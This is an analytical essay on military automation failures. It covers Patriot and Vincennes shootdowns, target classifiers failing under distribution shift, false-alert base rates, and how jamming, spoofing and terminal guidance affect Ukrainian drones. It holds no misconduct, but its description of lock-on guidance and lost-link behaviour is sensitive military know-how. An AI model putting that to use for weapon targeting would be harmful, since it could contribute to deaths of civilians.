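Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the two losses come to about one per 20,000 sorties. A register should give both figures, because a crew deciding whether to trust a launch recommendation needs the rate per engagement, while a pilot judging the danger of the flight home needs the rate per sortie.

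### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and displays. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used Aegis data tapes, which recorded the aircraft's course and height, as well as many of the operators' button presses.

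The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats throughout the airliner's seven-minute flight. One of the ship's guns had jammed. The crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell to the floor of the operations room. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat.

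An operator initially entered the aircraft as "unknown-assumed enemy". It had left an airfield that Iran used for both civilian and military flights, and was 27 minutes late. A sailor checked the airline timetable but found no matching flight, partly because the flight was late, the time zones differed and the room was dark, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

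About three minutes after take-off, the identification supervisor reported an IFF reply in Mode II, which military aircraft use, with a code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the IFF device did not follow a selected aircraft unless someone adjusted it by hand. It stayed set to the airfield's distance for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship, so it could still pick up replies from there. The weather that day let signals travel unusually far. Aegis never attached a Mode II code to the airliner's track.

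Another operator then added an F-14 label to one of the displays. An officer who saw the aircraft climbing called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles, but waited. In the last half-minute before the decision, the tactical information coordinator, whose job included reporting on tracks, began calling out that the aircraft was descending, though it was still climbing, at about 12,000 feet. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed the report on without checking the console in front of them, which would have shown the correct altitude. The adviser told investigators, "I had no reason to doubt them."

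The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and the crew of the Vincennes both treated the lack of a reply as evidence that the aircraft was hostile. The Vincennes repeatedly warned the airliner on civilian and military distress frequencies. The investigators thought the pilot probably wasn't listening to the civilian frequency because he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control. They also said the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. A register for either crew should list the innocent reasons for getting no reply and estimate how common each one is.

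### Did the crew trust the machine too much or too little?

Two recent articles give opposite accounts of the Flight 655 shootdown. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner as a fighter and that automation bias was a primary cause. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. They use the case to illustrate the harm that algorithm aversion can do.

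The official investigation supports neither version. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in endorsing it that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", so the crew had no civilian identification to reject. An operator, not Aegis, applied the F-14 label that Crootof mentions. Crootof also says the crew ignored hard data, such as a fighter being half the size of an airliner, but the ship's radar operators could not tell how big a contact was.

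Aegis accurately showed a steady climb and the Mode III code that the Bandar Abbas control tower had assigned to the airliner. The code was weak evidence that the aircraft was civilian, because military aircraft can also use Mode III. The climb was better evidence against an attack, and the investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if the system's data had been his only source. This supports part of what Kahn and colleagues say. But the key people trusted their colleagues too much, rather than considering the altitude reading and rejecting it out of distrust of the machine. The adviser, for example, never looked at the reading, and told investigators, "I reacted to people".

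Automation bias played a small part. The identification supervisor accepted a device's reading without checking which area it was set to receive signals from. The device's design made this an easy mistake, so the investigators recommended finding a way to make it follow the selected aircraft.

The diagnosis matters because automation bias and algorithm aversion call for opposite remedies. A navy that blames automation bias will train crews to question their displays, but on the Vincennes the altitude display was right and the people calling out altitudes were wrong. Blaming algorithm aversion would lead it to train crews to defer to the system, as the Patriot crews did. It would be more useful to record in a risk register that an operator's guess, once typed in, looks like something the computer has worked out. Possible safeguards include marking each label with its source and having someone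 read the altitude aloud from a console before the captain fires.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it. He also thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile". Crowe was defending Rogers's decision, but if he was right, the main hazard was the navy's practice of treating an unknown aircraft as an enemy beside a busy civilian air route, and better information about the flight might not have saved it.

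### Three explanations for such accidents

Ding compares three theories of how software contributes to military accidents. According to normal accidents theory, accidents are unavoidable in systems where parts interact in ways people struggle to foresee (complexity) and one problem leads to the next before anyone can intervene (tight coupling). In 1979, for example, American warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack after training data entered the system just as a circuit failed.

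The Patriot's ghost tracks fit this theory well. The Vincennes may offer another example. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then changed it to 4131, a number entered by another American ship, USS Sides. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway later suggested that some of the crew went on using 4474 after the system reassigned it to an American plane landing on an aircraft carrier. This would explain why they thought the airliner was descending. The official investigators ruled out a track crossover, but their timeline shows that one operator called up 4474 for five seconds when it belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away. That makes Dotterway's explanation more plausible but doesn't show that the false altitude reports came from this operator.

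Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons whom Ding quotes, uses the Patriot shootdowns to show that normal accidents can happen in military systems. But he also notes that testers had found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that nobody had corrected the problem or covered it in training. This weakens the case that the Tornado shootdown, at least, was unavoidable.

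Supporters of the more optimistic theory of high reliability organisations argue that some, such as the US Navy's nuclear submarine force, run hazardous technology safely because they learn from failures and defer to experienced people. They would point to the Patriot crews' inexperience and to the Vincennes officer coordinating air defence, who had not completed the qualification for that post. Ding also cites a *Newsweek* investigation in which a colleague said that the ship's tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and used the screen to hold sticky notes.

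Ding objects that even experienced crews would have struggled with so little time and information. This objection is more convincing for the Patriot than for the Vincennes, whose air-defence adviser could have read the correct altitude at a glance. Some of the crew on USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, thought the same aircraft was a regular passenger flight, and their captain judged it was no threat. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Vincennes, because the Sides was not in a gunfight and the airliner was not flying towards it.

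Ding's own explanation starts with how the military buys software. Under the "waterfall" model, officials fix the requirements, contractors build the system, and operators try it near the end, when changing the basic design is expensive. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had used similar systems in the Vietnam War. In the mid-1970s, he argued for an indicator showing how an aircraft's altitude was changing, but lost. Operators therefore had to work out the change themselves by comparing readings taken at different times. Six weeks after the shootdown, Crowe recommended that the navy consider displaying "ascending" or "descending" beside an aircraft.

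The Patriot had a similar history. In 1991, a Patriot system's computer lost precision after running for a long time without a restart, and the system failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but had not prioritised it because they doubted anyone would leave the computer on for so long. Hawley recalls an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

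Ding argues persuasively that official inquiries start too late in the sequence of events. The Vincennes report mentions Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. But almost any accident involving software can be traced to some earlier design decision, which doesn't prove that the decision was the main cause. The evidence for Ding's remedy, early consultation with users, is weaker. Ding's example is the software that the US Air Force used to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users, and when it began to fail they made several fixes within 12 hours. But this was a single 17-day operation, and, as Ding acknowledges, a fault would have had different consequences from those in the weapons cases. Early consultation also can't reveal every condition that operators will meet.

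Each theory would have put different entries on a risk list before these accidents:

| Explanation | Entry for a Patriot battery | Entry for the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, tightly coupled systems | Neighbouring radars may turn one aircraft into a false missile track | A track number may change while operators are still using the old one |
| Weak organisational practice | Crews have not practised false alarms, and inexperienced people hold key posts | An adviser may pass on a spoken report without checking the console |
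| Procurement that hears operators too late | Tests found aircraft classified as missiles, but crews have not been told | Operators must work out for themselves whether an aircraft is climbing |

The procurement entries would have been the easiest to write, because testers and engineers already knew the facts, but a battery commander or ship's captain could do the least about them. The register's "owner" column would have to name someone in the procurement office with the authority to delay or change the system. The unit would still need its own entry explaining how to operate safely until the system is changed.

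### After the inquiries

The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight and control. Army doctrine later required manual mode against aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles, according to Brookings. Against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews could still choose either mode and typically used automatic.

This rule would not have protected either aircraft shot down in 2003, because it relies on the computer to classify the target correctly. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so a crew following the new doctrine could have left the system on automatic in both cases. Manual mode does not fully solve the problem either. The operator who shot down White had approved the launch, and Hawley has since warned that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system and intervening when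 it fails.

The British recommendations would have been more useful to the Tornado's crew. The commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and wanted the cockpit warning to cover every type of transponder failure. Either measure could have revealed the fault while the crew still had time to follow the procedures for flying without IFF.

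Friendly aircraft are still at risk of being mistaken for missiles. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Both crew members ejected safely. The Vincennes is a counterexample to New Lines Magazine's argument, made about a later friendly-fire incident in Kuwait, that it is difficult to blame the fog of war when advanced militaries use billion-dollar technology. That ship had some of the best technology of its day, and much of the confusion arose inside its own operations room. Whether the Gettysburg's computer was at fault depends on what the ship's displays showed, who or what classified the jet as a missile, whether the jet answered IFF, and what the crew checked before they fired.

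## Target recognition outside the conditions it was trained for

The investigators of the Tornado shootdown could examine the Patriot's criteria for a hostile missile and see that they were too broad. An image classifier, a program that names what appears in a picture, has no written criteria, only numerical weights learned in training.

Developers train a classifier on pictures that people have labelled "tank", "lorry" or "bus". Project Maven's training set held at least 4 million labelled images of military objects, according to the encyclopedia entry *Project Maven*. The classifier represents a picture's pixels as numbers, then multiplies them by weights and adds the results, in many layers, to produce a score for each label. The scores are meaningless at first, but after each batch of pictures a training program compares them with the correct labels and slightly adjusts the weights so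 that those labels would score higher. Developers then test the classifier on pictures they held back. If those came from the same camera, season and place as the training set, the test can't show how well the classifier will work in other conditions.

A classifier's last step usually converts its scores for each label into percentages that add up to 100, and people call the highest one its confidence. Suppose the only labels are "tank", "lorry" and "bus", and the camera passes over a combine harvester. The classifier has to divide 100% among those three labels, and it may give 90% to "tank". That figure depends on how far the score for "tank" is ahead of the other two, and does not measure whether the picture resembles the training set. Developers can check that labels with 90% confidence are right nine times out of ten, but that result holds only for the kind of pictures they checked.

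A missile launcher has a different shape from above than from the side. Snow covers the ground that used to contrast with a vehicle, and netting breaks up the vehicle's outline. Each of these changes can lower a classifier's score for the correct label and raise its score for a wrong one, so it may give the wrong label with high confidence. A good wooden decoy has the features that the classifier associates with tanks, so a classifier working as trained should give it a high score as a tank. Developers can add "decoy" as a label, but they then need pictures of the enemy's decoys.

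### Recognising the background

A target classifier learns whatever distinguishes the labels in its training examples, which may not be the vehicle itself. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested this on synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds pictures of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and in any weather. For more than 25 years, researchers have measured progress on MSTAR, a public set of radar pictures of ten military vehicles. Modern classifiers identify about 99% of them correctly. Shaya blanked out the middle of every picture, leaving only a thin frame of ground without the vehicle, and trained a classifier on the result. It still identified the vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

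Researchers have known about this weakness in MSTAR for about 20 years but still report scores on the dataset. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, 2026) describes a model that answers questions about radar pictures and identifies fine details of targets with 98% accuracy. Without a test on blanked-out pictures, it is hard to know how much of that accuracy depends on the targets.

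Shaya then used a newer dataset, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scenery. A classifier trained on the two simplest, sandstone and bare soil, was right 97% of the time on other images from those places, but only 23% of the time around factories, city streets and woodland. Covering the background in both training and testing raised this to 31%, so the scenery had caused some of the errors. Shaya also tried a model that other researchers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It relied on the background even more, and was right only 17% of the time in the new scenes.

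The angle of the radar also matters. According to the survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), even a fairly small change of angle may alter which parts of a vehicle produce the strongest echoes. Shaya varied the radar's downward angle but kept the number of training pictures constant. When the nearest angle in the training set was 15 degrees from the test angle, the classifier was right 57% of the time on average. Accuracy fell to 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of pictures over more angles did not help, because it left fewer at the angle that mattered most.

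The most awkward result for a military is that adding training pictures from a new angle for most vehicle types can make the rest harder to recognise from that angle. Shaya gave the classifier pictures of 30 vehicle types at both an old and a new angle, and of another ten types at the old angle only. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, it recognised those ten types at the new angle 9% of the time, compared with 22% when none of the 40 types had training pictures at that angle. It mistook about 90% of the pictures of the ten types for one of the other 30, probably because it had come to treat the look of the new angle as a sign of the types it had seen there.

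An officer checking the system could easily overlook this, because the classifier scored a fairly good 69% on the 30 types. Shaya calls the wrong names "confident", but the published results show which label the classifier chose, not its confidence. The proposed safeguard does not depend on confidence. An aircraft records the angle of each picture, so software can compare that angle with the nearest one in the training pictures for each type of vehicle and send the case to an analyst if the gap is large. To use this safeguard, the unit needs to know what is in the training set, which a supplier may not have told it.

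### From the Air Force test to Maven in the snow

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official, disclosed a test in which an experimental targeting program overestimated its own accuracy. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported that the program did well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, while its own confidence implied 90%.

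Simpson found the system's confidence more worrying than its low accuracy, and blamed the people who had supplied the wrong training data. The test can't show which change caused the failure, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed at once. Shaya's results make the angle a plausible cause.

Reported accuracy for Project Maven varied even more. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week after combat trials began in 2017, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, says more than half of the early detections were wrong. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), Manson also reports that accuracy in unfamiliar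 terrain was below 30%, and at times below 10%.

In 2024, Bloomberg published figures comparing Maven with soldiers. According to a summary by Nordot, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, with Maven's figure falling to 30% in snow. Another summary, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, gives the same two main figures for "objects" in general and adds that the training data emphasised deserts. Neither summary gives the soldiers' result in snow, which was probably also lower, so the drop to 30% doesn't show how much more the weather affected Maven than the soldiers. It is also unclear whether "60%" means that Maven found 60% of the tanks or that 60% of the things it called tanks were tanks. The difference matters to a commander deciding whether to act on an alert.

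In Ukraine, algorithms trained for Middle Eastern and Afghan deserts could not recognise tanks in the snow, Manson told The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026). The Americans retrained the software on new satellite images of Russian equipment, and it became much better at finding tanks. This worked because satellites could photograph plenty of Russian tanks. A unit that meets a new kind of launcher may have only a few pictures of it. In either case, the register should state what analysts will do until the retrained model arrives.

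### Recognition in 2026

Recent studies of military images show that a model can still perform very well in one setting and poorly in another. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector, a model that both finds and names objects in a picture, on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle without camouflage. They measured its performance by mean average precision (mAP), which has a maximum of 100 and accounts for missed objects, false alarms, wrong names and badly placed boxes around objects. The detector scored 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Most of the vehicles were close to the camera and easy to see, but the detector had difficulty telling one type from another when branches or netting hid the details.

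Collecting hundreds of photographs of camouflaged enemy vehicles is hard, so Stein and colleagues used generative AI to add camouflage to the photographs they already had. This raised the detector's score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, with no loss on uncamouflaged ones. Drawing black bars across the training photographs also raised the score, to 62.6, because the detector had to learn to recognise partly hidden vehicles. The effect of the generated images varied with the kind of camouflage. For foliage, the score rose from 54.1 to 74.2, but for multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering that the image generator reproduced badly, it fell from 75.4 to 70.9. The researchers then tuned the generator on 14 examples of the real covering and used more synthetic pictures, which raised the multi-spectral score to 79.8 but reduced the overall gain. A military can therefore prepare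 a detector for camouflage it expects, if it has a few good examples. The test set had only 303 camouflaged photographs, all taken from the web, so the exact scores could change with a larger set.

Good civilian models can also perform poorly on military footage. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The footage was new and private, so none of the models could have trained on it. The best family reached an average precision of only about 30%, even though the detectors only had to find people and vehicles, without telling a tank from a van. Extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities improved results on footage shot from the air but worsened them on footage shot from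 the ground.

Liezenga and colleagues found that objects were harder to recognize from the air, at least partly because they look smaller. Their data can't fully separate the effect of the aerial view from the effects of place and weather, because all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway. They conclude that training on military data is still crucial. Larger models did better in their tests, so a large model trained on an army's own footage would probably do much better than 30%, but a small drone may not have the computing power to run it.

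Test sets often leave out the conditions that make recognition difficult. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of cameras that watch for drones, found that existing datasets often cover too little bad weather and too few seasons. A supplier can honestly report a high score on such a dataset, so the buyer has to ask in which months and in what weather the pictures were taken.

### When most alerts are false

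A detector can also become less useful even when the pictures haven't changed. Suppose it finds 90% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles. A larger share of the vehicles it flags will be false alarms on a road through a market town, where one vehicle in 100 is a target, than on a road near the front, where 20 in 100 are.

| Out of 10,000 vehicles | Market town | Near the front |
|---|---|---|
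| Targets | 100 | 2,000 |
| Targets the detector flags | 90 | 1,800 |
| Other vehicles | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| Other vehicles it flags | 495 | 400 |
| Alerts that are right | 90 of 585 (15%) | 1,800 of 2,200 (82%) |

The software is the same on both roads, but the town has so many harmless vehicles that the 5% wrongly flagged far outnumber the real targets. The software correctly flags 90% of targets, so if p is the proportion of vehicles that are targets, the proportion of alerts that are correct is 0.9p ÷ (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)). The Patriot crews in Iraq faced an extreme version of this imbalance, with more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile.

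A target recognition system's overall success rate does not show how often it will mistake a civilian building for a target. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) describes hypothetical software that distinguishes a missile launcher from a church steeple and a hospital tower with 90% success. The paper treats this as a 10% likelihood that the software will identify a hospital or church as the target. But the errors could all be missed launchers, or all be hospitals flagged as launchers, and the number of flagged hospitals depends on how many the software examines. The paper's broader point, that 90% is not good enough for choosing targets, still holds.

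On the town road, more than five alerts in six are false, so the analyst may start to ignore them all. On the road near the front, most alerts are right, so the analyst may start approving them without checking them, even though 400 are for harmless vehicles. A commander who learned to trust the detector at the front would be badly misled if the unit then moved to the town.

A second detector of the same quality would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. In the town, both detectors would flag 81 of the 100 targets and about 25 of the other vehicles, so about 77% of the vehicles flagged by both would be targets. Most of this benefit disappears if both make the same mistakes. Developers can instead raise the score required to trigger an alert, which reduces false alarms but misses more targets.

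Distribution shift lowers the share of correct alerts further. If an unfamiliar season doubled the rate of false alarms to 10%, only about 8% of alerts in the town would be correct, even if the detector still found every target it found before. The register therefore needs to record, for each place and season, the proportion of targets found, the proportion of other vehicles flagged, and an estimate of the proportion of vehicles that are targets. That estimate will often be a guess, but a planner can at least calculate the share of correct alerts for a low guess and a high one.

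### Does better detection protect civilians?

Lewis found that misidentification had caused more civilian deaths in Afghanistan than commanders realised, which is a good reason to hope that better recognition would save lives. Manson told The Verge that before Maven, the US military sometimes analysed as little as 4% of the drone video it collected. People can also misread the video they do watch. Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, describes a 2015 strike in Ramadi, Iraq, that killed a child whom the attackers had taken for "an unknown heavy object". Reviewers saw the mistake when they watched the video on a 62-inch high-definition television. Software that reliably recognised people might have caught it in time, and so might a larger screen.

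Kraus quotes a member of Maven's staff who blamed Google's resistance to the project for a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, arguing that AI on the drone's video feed would have saved them. This is possible, but the official inquiry, as quoted by Airwars, found that trees and a courtyard overhang had limited the view, and software can't recognise people who do not appear in the video. Another team member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot". Such certainty is hard to accept after the Patriot shootdowns, although the Patriot's classifier worked differently from Maven's.

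Connected systems could also catch mistakes unrelated to image quality. In 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because a map showed it at its old address. Someone had doubts and called to check, but could not reach the right person in time. Manson suggests that connected digital systems could make such doubts much easier to raise, but could also pass along a wrong target faster. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This would help only if someone had time to look at the mismatch.

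A strike in Syria shows how a correct detection can lead to harm. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, reports that most of the surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, who survived, later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm.

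The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was about who was inside it. A vehicle detector can't establish that, and a more accurate one would have found the same vehicle. A register for the raid would have needed an entry for vehicles that appear suddenly near the compound, with a rule on what else observers must see before anyone fires.

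The figures on American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017 are difficult to interpret. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, Airwars recorded 64 alleged strikes in the two years before, with at least 25 civilians killed, and 153 in the two years after, with at least 79 killed. About one strike in seven reportedly killed or injured civilians before Maven, and more than one in five did afterwards.

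Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The growth in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise to 0.52 deaths per strike accounts for about 19. Better recognition should have lowered deaths per strike, so the rise is evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians, though only weak evidence because so much else changed.

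Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The Obama administration had already widened the authority for strikes in 2016, according to The War Horse's *The surge nobody's talking about*, so the earlier period was not stable either. A senior Somali security official also told The Nation's *Death From Above* that there was not enough intelligence on the ground to justify air strikes. Looser rules and poor intelligence could explain the whole increase, even if software contributed nothing to it.

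It is unclear how much the troops used Maven. Kraus writes that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, and only later found it helpful. For part of the two years "after Maven", it may have influenced no strikes. According to *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the investigation, developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Somalia was therefore not an unfamiliar environment for the software, and the early mistakes there can't simply be attributed to distribution shift.

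The death counts are uncertain too. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars compiles its records from official statements, local news, social media and military documents. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only incidents with fair reporting or official confirmation. The two periods in the new analysis alone total 104, so it presumably includes some incidents with weaker evidence. The US military has confirmed only five deaths.

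Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir, which makes Maven's main platform, told the investigators that the technology was critical to protecting civilians. Neither side can prove its case in public while the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used AI. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* describes a later case with the same problem, a strike in which the US military acknowledged killing Abdul Rahman al-Rawi. An American official had said that computer vision was helping to identify threats, but this doesn't establish that it identified the target of that strike.

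Kraus warns that commanders who can find targets more efficiently may order more strikes, a problem that would remain even if the software detected targets perfectly. If software halved the civilian deaths per strike while the number of strikes tripled, total civilian deaths would rise by half. A unit that wants to know whether its detector protects civilians therefore has to count strikes as well as mistakes. It should also log whether a person or the software detected each target first, and what the person checked before the attack.

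## Lost links: jammed drones in Ukraine and unmanned boats in US Navy tests

An analyst can correct a detector's mistake only if the picture reaches the analyst and an order can reach the weapon. In Ukraine, both armies work hard to break these links. Two US Navy tests of unmanned boats off California went wrong in the summer of 2025 with no enemy present, reportedly in part because pieces of software failed to communicate with each other.

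### What each kind of interference takes away

A remotely piloted drone normally depends on two sets of radio signals. The control link carries the pilot's commands to the drone and video back to the pilot. Signals from satellite navigation systems such as GPS let the drone calculate its position.

An enemy jams a drone's link to its pilot by transmitting strong radio noise on the same frequencies, so the pilot loses the video, the controls or both. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, describes two Russian methods. Portable jammers cover roughly 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target, so a drone loses contact with its pilot during the final approach. Larger jammers with powerful generators disrupt much wider areas.

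A register entry for "enemy jamming" would leave out other causes of a lost link. Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, commander of the country's Unmanned Systems Forces. Hills and tall buildings can block the signal too.

When satellite navigation is jammed, a drone loses track of its position, but its pilot may still be able to steer by landmarks on the video. Jamming causes more trouble for a long-range drone on a preset route. Ukrainian drones heading deep into Russia usually follow more than 1,000 waypoints, and they have to cross a strip of jamming about 60 km wide along the border. Some find their position by comparing sensor readings with stored satellite and terrain data.

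False navigation signals ("spoofing") imitate those from satellites, causing the drone's receiver to calculate the wrong position. The drone may then turn to correct an error it has not made. Spoofing is harder to plan for than jamming because software can detect a lost signal and switch to a backup, but a spoofed signal is strong and looks normal. A second way of measuring position can show that the first is wrong, though comparing camera images with a map would work badly over open sea.

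A drone's communications link, like a classifier, works reliably only within a certain range of conditions. The American company Skydio built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, for places like Iraq and Afghanistan where there was little or no jamming. The X2 used fixed frequencies, and in 2022 Russian jammers cut its communications and shortened its range. Skydio's teams visited Ukraine more than 30 times over the next two years while developing a replacement.

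### What a drone can do without its pilot

Lost-link behaviour takes five main forms, and each depends on something that the interference may also have removed.

| Behaviour | What the drone needs | How it could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the launch point | A reliable position and enough power | False signals lead it elsewhere, or it carries a live warhead back to its own troops |
| Loiter | Enough power, and some prospect of regaining the link | It runs out of power and falls wherever it happens to be |
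| Land | Clear ground below | It comes down on a busy road, or the enemy captures it |
| Continue | A heading or a planned route | It flies past the point where its pilot expected to regain control |
| Attack a target already selected | A lock on that target | Civilians or friendly troops have moved in since the selection |

The right response to a lost link can change during a single flight. Returning is a sensible default for a camera drone a kilometre from its unit, but a one-way attack drone that turned back whenever it met jamming would seldom reach its target.

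VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, lets a drone continue on its course when jamming disrupts its link to the pilot. The pilot's screen shows the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the strength of the link with the interference. When the ratio falls close to zero or below, the pilot holds a steady altitude and switches on a cruise control that fixes the drone's altitude, speed and direction. The drone then flies through the jammed area, and the pilot regains control on the far side.

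This works if the far side is where the pilot thinks it is. A drone that stays in cruise control for ten minutes at 100 km/h travels almost 17 km. A register for such a drone would need a maximum time in that mode and a decision about what happens when the time runs out.

### Terminal guidance, from selection to impact

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through its final approach. Ukrainian forces use it mostly on small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video from the nose camera. Trench Art dates the large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 on short-range drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

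With VGI-9, the pilot enters a PIN before each mission to activate the targeting function, so an enemy who captures the drone can't use it. The pilot flies to the target area and searches the video, with an enlarged picture in one corner of the screen. After visually confirming a target, the pilot locks on to it and the software takes over steering. While the link lasts, the pilot can make small corrections, for instance to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest. If the link fails, the drone continues to impact.

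The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian developer, sells a camera and a small computer that do much the same job for about $50 to $100. The pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame, a second flies the drone, and a neural network adjusts the outline as the target moves.

The software can do all of this without identifying the target. The Kyiv Independent compares the lock to the focus tracking on a decent camera. If the pilot selects a farm tractor, the software will follow the tractor. The software can also lose its target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. If a civilian car had been beside the vehicle instead of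 the debris, the same fault could have killed someone the pilot had not selected.

A pilot with an abort command can call off the attack after lock-on until the link fails. If the software accepts only small corrections after lock-on, the last chance to call off the attack is at lock-on itself, even with a perfect link. CSIS writes that Ukrainian operators can override autonomous functions, but an override has to reach the drone. Ukrainian pilots also deal with signal delays of two or three seconds, which shorten the time they have to abort. A pilot who sees a child run into the picture just before the link drops may already be too late.

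How long a drone flies without a pilot depends on the distance it has to cover. Litnarovych reports in *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone* that The Fourth Law's software takes over for the final 500 metres. A rival system, ZIR, locks on from a kilometre away. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a drone crosses a 300-metre jamming zone in about 11 seconds, 500 metres in 18 and a kilometre in 36. In 36 seconds, a person can walk 50 metres and a bus at 40 km/h can travel 400 metres.

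The pilot can't be sure which of these times applies, because the enemy chooses where to put the jammer. A cautious planner would assume the link will fail at lock-on, and would require the pilot to check the surroundings for the whole remaining flight before locking on.

### How much guidance improves the hit rate

CSIS puts the success rate of strikes at around 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80% with it. Breaking Defense reported these figures in March 2025. They come from interviews, not from a trial comparing similar pilots and targets with and without the software. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed with the figures, but some of those companies sell drones or guidance systems.

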